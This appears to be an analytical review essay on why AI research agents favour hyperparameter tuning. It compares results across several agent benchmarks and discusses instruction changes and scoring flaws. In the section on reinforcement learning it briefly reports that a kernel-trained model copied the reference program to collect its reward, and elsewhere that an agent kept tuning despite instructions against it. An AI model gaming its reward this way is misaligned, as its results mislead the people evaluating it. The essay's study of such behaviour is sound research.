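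On research tasks, different agents mostly fail in the same places. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), which has 40 tasks from ten scientific fields, reports a median correlation of 0.77 between different agents' scores across tasks. Random errors would not make the same tasks hard for every agent, although differences in task length could. Garikaparthi and colleagues found similar bottlenecks after changing the scaffold, and a second model repeated nearly all the failures in the shadow evaluations. None of the 135 follow-up papers succeeded, though they were judged by a very strict rule.

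That leaves feedback and judgement, which together fit the evidence best. Giving agents a good score to work toward made a large difference even when the method was left open, and it made human advice less necessary, at least in the alignment study. But agents in MLS-Bench had a score and still did worse, on the whole, when they could divide their computing budget among experiments of different sizes. The agents in the shadow evaluations had plenty of feedback from written reviews, but they added caveats when they needed a better experiment.

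The two explanations predict the same result when a question comes without a measure of success, because the agent then has to create its own feedback, which takes judgement to do well. The agent that counted words to measure personality traits, for example, got poor feedback because it chose a poor measure. The effects of feedback and length are also hard to separate when each experiment takes days, because the agent gets fewer results from the same budget. Chen and colleagues expect automated work on alignment to slow down for this reason once the failures being studied appear only in long runs.

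A shadow evaluation could test whether agents fall short because they lack feedback or because they have poor judgement. The original authors would give one agent their own measure of success and leave another to devise one, with the same question and budget. If the first agent wrote an acceptable paper, the missing measure would have been the main obstacle. If it raised its score on that measure but still ran experiments that did not answer the question, the problem would be judgement.

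## Why agents spend so much of their effort on tuning

In 2025, Nathani and colleagues found that agents in MLGym improved their baselines mostly by finding better hyperparameters. Later studies of better models describe the same pattern. More than half of the code changes in AI4AI-Bench affected only how training ran. Tuning was also the most common kind of change that Opus 4.6 made on AGENT4SCI's scientific tasks.

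These figures show how often agents tune, but a three-day run by Zhong and colleagues gives a better idea of how much of their time it takes. They gave Opus 4.6 a harder version of the PFDelta task, with a power grid of 2,000 buses. Opus tried several kinds of network and loss function in the first 12 hours, then spent the other 60 adjusting learning rates in six rounds. It did this even though its instructions discouraged tuning and required it to check every hour whether it was drifting into it.

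### Ninety-four per cent of the variance

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, disputes that agents mostly tune. Two agents, running Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out 10,469 experiments in 27 days on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. Each experiment combined a pre-trained backbone that describes the video frames, an encoder that relates the frames to each other over time, and settings for the loss and the training. Li grouped 838 of the experiments by backbone and encoder and calculated

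η² = Σ *n_g*(*m_g* − *m*)² / Σ (*y_i* − *m*)²,

where *n_g* and *m_g* are the number of experiments and the average score in group *g*, *m* is the overall average and *y_i* is the score of experiment *i*. This is the share of the variation in scores that lies between the groups. It came to 0.94, so the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variance and everything else, including the hyperparameters, explained 6%.

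But the share of variance a choice explains doesn't measure how much effort the agent spent on it. Suppose an agent runs ten experiments with a weak backbone that scores about 0.55, switches to a better one that scores about 0.90, and spends its next 90 experiments tuning hyperparameters. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.02, architecture explains 96% of the variance, even though the agent changed it only once.

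Li's figure also depends on how many experiments each group contains, and it falls from 94% to 50% with ten from each group. Most of the remaining 50% probably reflects the single decision to use V-JEPA 2, a network pre-trained on video rather than still images. All of the 100 best results used it, and among the experiments that did, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance. The agents' prompts also required diversity, which periodically pushed them back to exploring, so Li's instructions caused some of the architecture search.

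On a second set of collision videos, architecture explained 75% of the variance. That analysis used 31 randomly drawn configurations, so the result is evidence about the task but not about how agents behave. The small sample also inflates the figure, because with so few experiments per combination of backbone and encoder, chance differences count as differences between architectures.

Li also reports a figure closer to a measure of effort, which is that automated hyperparameter sweeps made up 7.6% of the experiments and 13% of the top 100. The true share of sweeps may be higher, because about 9,670 experiments are not labeled as sweeps, but the agents proposed at most 8,415 configurations (three to five in each of 1,683 research cycles). Some of these proposals could also be tuning, since an agent can propose the same architecture again with a different learning rate.

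### What tuning achieves by itself

Zhong and colleagues measured the contribution of tuning more directly by running Opus 4.6 on six benchmarks and allowing it only to tune. It had the usual 12 hours and eight GPUs. It could use random search or TPE, an algorithm that learns which settings tend to work well and proposes similar ones. It could not change the loss, the backbone or any other part of the structure of the model it was tuning.

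| Benchmark | Usual gain, average of four runs | Gain from tuning alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | 0.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| DART-Eval | 6.1% | 2.7% | 44% |
| TIDMAD | 7.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| CheMixHub | 11.6% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Mars-Bench | 45.9% | 4.3% | 9% |
| PFDelta | 47.9% | 4.6% | 10% |

Where the usual gain was large, tuning alone recovered only about a tenth of it. The restriction to tuning also ruled out routine changes such as a stronger backbone, so the rest of the gain did not necessarily come from invention. The search covered only the settings in the baseline's configuration file, whereas an unrestricted agent can add new ones. Still, if agents spend so much effort on tuning when it supplies well under half of their improvement, that needs explaining.

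### Small gains are a safe bet

Agents may tune so much because benchmarks reward it. Suppose each tuning experiment has a 30% chance of raising the score by one point, while a new method takes five experiments to get working and has a 10% chance of raising the score by ten points. Tuning then gains an average of 0.3 points per experiment, compared with 0.2 for a new method. An agent with a small budget should therefore tune first and switch to new methods only when a tuning experiment's chance of success drops below 20%.

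*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) compared the two strategies under the same budget. It used autoresearch, a program Andrej Karpathy published in 2026. The agent makes one change to a training script, trains a small language model for a fixed time (five minutes here), and keeps the change only if the validation score improves. One group of runs allowed any change, and another forbade changes to the architecture. Both used GPT-5.4 in Codex, with about 100 experiments per run.

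On English text, the starting model needed 1.153 bits to encode each byte. Tuning alone lowered this to 1.147, while agents with full freedom lowered it to 1.123, so changes to the architecture accounted for about 80% of the improvement. On molecules written as strings of characters, tuning alone did better, improving the score by about 0.015 bits, compared with 0.010 for full freedom. Both groups had the same number of experiments, so the agents that tried new architectures presumably had fewer left for tuning. On protein sequences, the differences were too small to show which strategy was better.

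An agent that always tunes would therefore have done well on molecules and missed most of the available gain on English. Wijaya suggests only tuning when the data has few symbols and short sequences. That advice rests on three to five runs per group and very short training. When Wijaya trained 20 architectures for five minutes and again for two hours, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.54, so some architectures that looked bad in the short runs might have done well with more time.

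Similarly, the May 2026 version of *FML-bench* found that the simplest of six agents did about as well as one with a more complex search strategy. It compares the agents on 18 research tasks, with the same model (GPT-5.4), the same code editor and a budget of 100 experiments per run. Autoresearch, the simplest agent, averaged an improvement of 0.192 on a normalised scale. The AI Scientist-v2, which searches a tree of ideas in several stages, averaged 0.193, and the other four did clearly worse.

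Autoresearch did best on tasks with dense opportunities, where small code changes often help, and stalled on tasks with sparse opportunities, where they rarely do. This is expected, because it keeps only changes that help immediately. If each change has a 20% chance of helping, 100 experiments should yield about 20 improvements, but if the chance is 1%, the agent has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding none. Broader searches did better on the sparse tasks because they keep several lines of work open. An agent that starts with small changes and branches out only when progress stops beat all six other agents, though its designers built it after seeing how those agents had done.

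The 2025 version of the same benchmark favoured broad exploration, but the later one finds no significant link between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final score. Scores were higher when an agent improved early, moved far from the baseline code and kept going in roughly the same direction. The distance measure responds more to changes in the program's structure than to edited numbers, so runs confined to tuning may do worse. Alternatively, successful runs may end up further from the baseline because they have more improvements to keep.

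Incentives explain why agents start with tuning better than they explain why agents continue. In the three-day power-grid run, Opus had plenty of time to try risky ideas but kept adjusting the learning rate. An agent responding to incentives would have changed its approach once the gains from tuning became small.

### Whether agents have better ideas

Agents may spend so much effort on tuning because they have few new ideas. The experts who read the MLS-Bench submissions found few new mechanisms, and the AutoLab study accepted only three of 252 solutions as novel. Wijaya's agents also relied on ideas that are well known to people who design language models. Two of their most widely useful changes were grouped query attention, in which parts of the attention step share some of their calculations, and gated linear units, which control how much of a signal passes through a layer.

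Li's counterexample is the best dashcam model, which paired V-JEPA 2 with Zipformer, an encoder designed for speech recognition. Li says no human had proposed this combination. It's a good and unusual idea, but both parts already existed. The agents also thought of joining the outputs of three backbones, which wasn't among Li's initial options. The best of more than 50 versions came tenth.

A lack of invention can explain why agents rarely produce new methods, but not why they prefer adjusting a learning rate to trying one of the many known methods that improve results more. Opus knows how to swap a backbone or change a loss function, since it sometimes does these things in AGENT4SCI.

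Repeated runs suggest that the models can find better ideas, but not reliably. With the same instructions and budget each time, Opus found its new training objective for PFDelta in only two of four runs.

Wijaya found another sign that chance plays a large part. The best architectures for molecules, proteins and English differed, but when Wijaya moved 41 of the agents' improvements to the other kinds of data, every one worked there with a loss of less than 1%. The architectures therefore seem to have differed because of the order in which the agents tried things, not because each kind of data needed its own design.

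### Telling agents to do something else

If tuning is only a default, then different instructions should change it. Zhong and colleagues wrote three short documents for their agents to use during a run:

- The first has the agent play a "crazy research scientist" who despises hyperparameter tuning. Before it touches any code, four subagents review the literature on the science and on machine learning. The agent then divides its ideas into bold and safe ones.
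- The second covers how to run experiments. The bold ideas go first, all GPUs have to stay busy, and the agent may not spend its first round tuning the baseline or rerunning it with different random seeds.
- The third is an hourly checklist, with questions such as whether an expert in the field would find the current experiments interesting.

The table compares the results with and without these documents. The means are as published, and the other figures are calculated from the results for the 20 benchmarks.

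| Agent | Mean gain | Median gain | Mean without PFDelta and Mars-Bench | Benchmarks below the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% | 5.6% | 5.4% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with instructions | 20.1% | 8.5% | 13.8% | 1 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 4 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) with instructions | 8.1% | 5.5% | 7.3% | 5 |

Opus did better on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, and its average more than doubled even without the two outliers. Codex improved on 12, but on PFDelta it went from a gain of 4.6% to a loss of 12.8%, so bold ideas can also make results worse.

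Some of Opus's extra gain came from different ideas. On CarbonGlobe, its default solution combined 14 copies of the published model, which forecasts forest carbon one step at a time and feeds each forecast into the next. With the instructions, Opus instead combined eight networks that each forecast all the steps at once. The gain rose from 14.7% to 35.3%, and training took less than 6 GPU-hours instead of 49. Forecasting was about 500 times as fast as with the published model, a speedup that tuning that model could not have achieved.

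On PFDelta the gain rose from 64.4% to 91.0%. Opus made the power balance error the main training objective, then refined each answer until it nearly satisfied the power equations. This uses the physics well, but the extra calculation isn't penalized because PFDelta's score doesn't include running time.

Elsewhere the instructions mostly led to more of the usual engineering. On Mars-Bench, TreeFinder and GEO-Bench-2 (a set of satellite images), Opus used larger backbones, combined several models and averaged predictions over altered copies of each image. These models took more than ten times as long to run as the baselines. Zhong and colleagues describe the gains across most of the suite as marginal and driven by engineering.

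The agents received all three documents together, so the improvement could come from the literature reviews, from busier GPUs or from the advice against tuning. Zhong and colleagues wrote the documents after studying how agents had failed on these same benchmarks, and they acknowledge that the benefit may not carry over fully to other benchmarks.

Results from other benchmarks support the idea that agents tune partly by default, and that changing this takes more than a request. In MLS-Bench, asking for scientific innovation instead of engineering made little difference to Opus's scores. But TrainExplorer's agents switched strategy far more often after a planning stage, and agents in the alignment study proposed more unusual methods when a rule rejected conventional ones. In AI4AI-Bench, agents changed how the model learned far more often at the highest level of reasoning effort than at the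 lowest.

Agents can stop following even strong instructions during a long run, as Opus did when it spent 60 hours on learning rates. Codex, given the same instructions and power-grid task, spent about a day on losses and architectures, then used the network's answer as the starting point for a few steps of a conventional solver. This old technique worked far better than more tuning, cutting the error by 99.5% compared with 88% for Opus, although each answer took about 16 times as long to compute.

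### Training on tasks with quick answers

AI companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as coding exercises with tests. This training may make models more likely to choose small changes that give quick, clear results, and tuning consists of such changes. This would explain why agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all tuned so often in AGENT4SCI.

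The evidence for this account is indirect. Kevin, a model trained on kernel tasks, sometimes copied the reference program to collect its reward. In MLS-Bench, a model trained on feedback from two test settings got worse in a third setting it could not see. Both cases show that training on a score can make a model pursue it too narrowly, but neither shows that such training makes a model tune.

Reinforcement learning may cause research agents to tune so much, but this is a conjecture. The models could equally have picked up this shared habit from the text they learned from, which contains many papers and training scripts with carefully adjusted settings. There is also some evidence against a simple version of the explanation. Stronger models in AI4AI-Bench changed the learning method more often than weaker ones, even though companies have probably not cut back on reinforcement learning. To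 test the idea properly, a company would have to give a model the same research tasks before and after reinforcement learning and compare how often it tuned.

### Tuned baselines and human progress

Human researchers tune too. The two researchers in the weak-to-strong study spent seven days tuning four published methods. If much of the progress people report also comes from better settings, then tuning is a reasonable way for agents to spend their effort.

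AGENT4SCI gives some idea of how much a better baseline can matter. When Zhong and colleagues reproduced the published models, three of them came out better than in the original papers because of changes that involved no new method:

| Benchmark | What changed in the baseline | Published | Reproduced | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Codex's gain over published | Codex's gain over reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
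| MassSpecGym | a different rule for choosing which saved model to keep | 14.64 | 16.14 | 18.43 | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| DART-Eval | training all of the network's parameters, not a small added set | 0.515 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| GEO-Bench-2 | a new, more carefully tuned training script | 43.10 | 45.90 | 44.60 | 3.5% | −2.8% |

Codex beat the best model's published figure in all three cases. Its gains look smaller against the stronger reproduced baselines: the first shrinks by nearly half, the second almost disappears, and the third becomes a loss. Someone who published a new method with Codex's score on GEO-Bench-2 could have claimed a new best result, but training the baseline with a better script would have erased it. The differences between the published and reproduced figures don't come entirely from tuning in the strict sense, and the test conditions may not match exactly, but the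 differences are about as large as many of the gains agents achieve.

Tuning does deserve more respect than it usually gets. In half of AGENT4SCI's source papers, the researchers had already tuned the baseline, in seven cases with a systematic search. But researchers tune for comparison as well as for a higher score, since they have to tune the old method as carefully as the new one to find out whether the new one adds anything. An agent that tunes only its own submission doesn't test this, and its settings may be useless for the next dataset, which is why Lyu and colleagues count such work as engineering.

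AGENT4SCI has no human comparison, so we can't tell from it whether a person with the same 12 hours would have tuned less than the agents, more, or about as much.

### How well agents tune

Two recent studies compare how well agents tune hyperparameters with how well search algorithms do, which were in use long before language-model agents. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) uses autoresearch for the comparison. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with 30 tasks from published research code in areas such as image recognition, forecasting and reinforcement learning.

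In each task, the agent sees the result of a baseline run and then gets five further runs. Before each one, it reads the earlier settings, scores and logs and chooses new values from a fixed set of hyperparameters. It can't edit the code. To save computing power, each run uses about 10% of the original training budget. The score is

(*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*),

limited to between −1 and 1, where *b* is the baseline's result, *s* is the result of the fifth run and *a* is the result that the paper or code repository reports. If the baseline has 70% accuracy and the reported result is 80%, an agent that finishes at 74% scores 0.4 and one that finishes at 68% scores −0.2.

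| Agent or algorithm | Average score | Tasks where the last run beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 60.0% |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 45.6% |
| Random search | −0.034 | 48.9% |
| TPE | −0.113 | 40.0% |

The better agents clearly beat the three classical algorithms at the bottom of the table. (BOHB combines a search like TPE's with a rule that gives promising settings more training time.) But the test favours the agents. Five runs are very few for an algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the problem, while a language model has been trained on text about similar models and can suggest sensible values from the first run.

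The scoring rule matters even more, since it counts the last run rather than the best one. Random search doesn't learn from its earlier runs, so its fifth run is another random draw. In practice, users would keep the best of the five. If every draw had an independent 49% chance of beating the baseline, at least one of five would do so 97% of the time (1 − 0.51⁵). The real figure would be lower because some baselines are much harder to beat than others, but random search would still score far higher than it does in the table. The results therefore show that agents are good at making a few well-informed guesses, but they are little evidence of how well agents do in long searches.

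Agents do use the results they see as they work. When Huai and colleagues hid the results of intermediate runs from Qwen3-32B, its average score fell from 0.148 to 0.052. The remaining third of its score must have come from the baseline's result and what the model already knew. Several agents also scored lower after a good early run. Kimi-2.6, for instance, dropped at its fourth attempt before recovering at the fifth. Even Sonnet 4.6 finished no better than the baseline on seven of the 30 tasks.

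In a longer search, an agent can fit its choices too closely to the validation data, a problem that five runs are too few to show. In another three-day run by Zhong and colleagues, Codex trained 80 to 100 models on CarbonGlobe and blended their forecasts in about 277 stages, keeping whatever lowered the validation error at each stage. That error fell by 37%, but the result on the test set was 25% worse than the baseline. Overfitting may not explain the whole difference, because the paper's table gives the 37% figure for the blend and the 25% figure for a single model.

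Some of the settings that Li's agents adjusted did nothing. One bug made the code ignore their choice of loss function, and another made it average the frames whichever pooling method they picked. The two agents had results from thousands of experiments, but Li reports that it took human debugging to fix the bugs, which had affected most of the campaign. The agents might have found the bugs much sooner if they had checked that each setting had an effect before tuning it.
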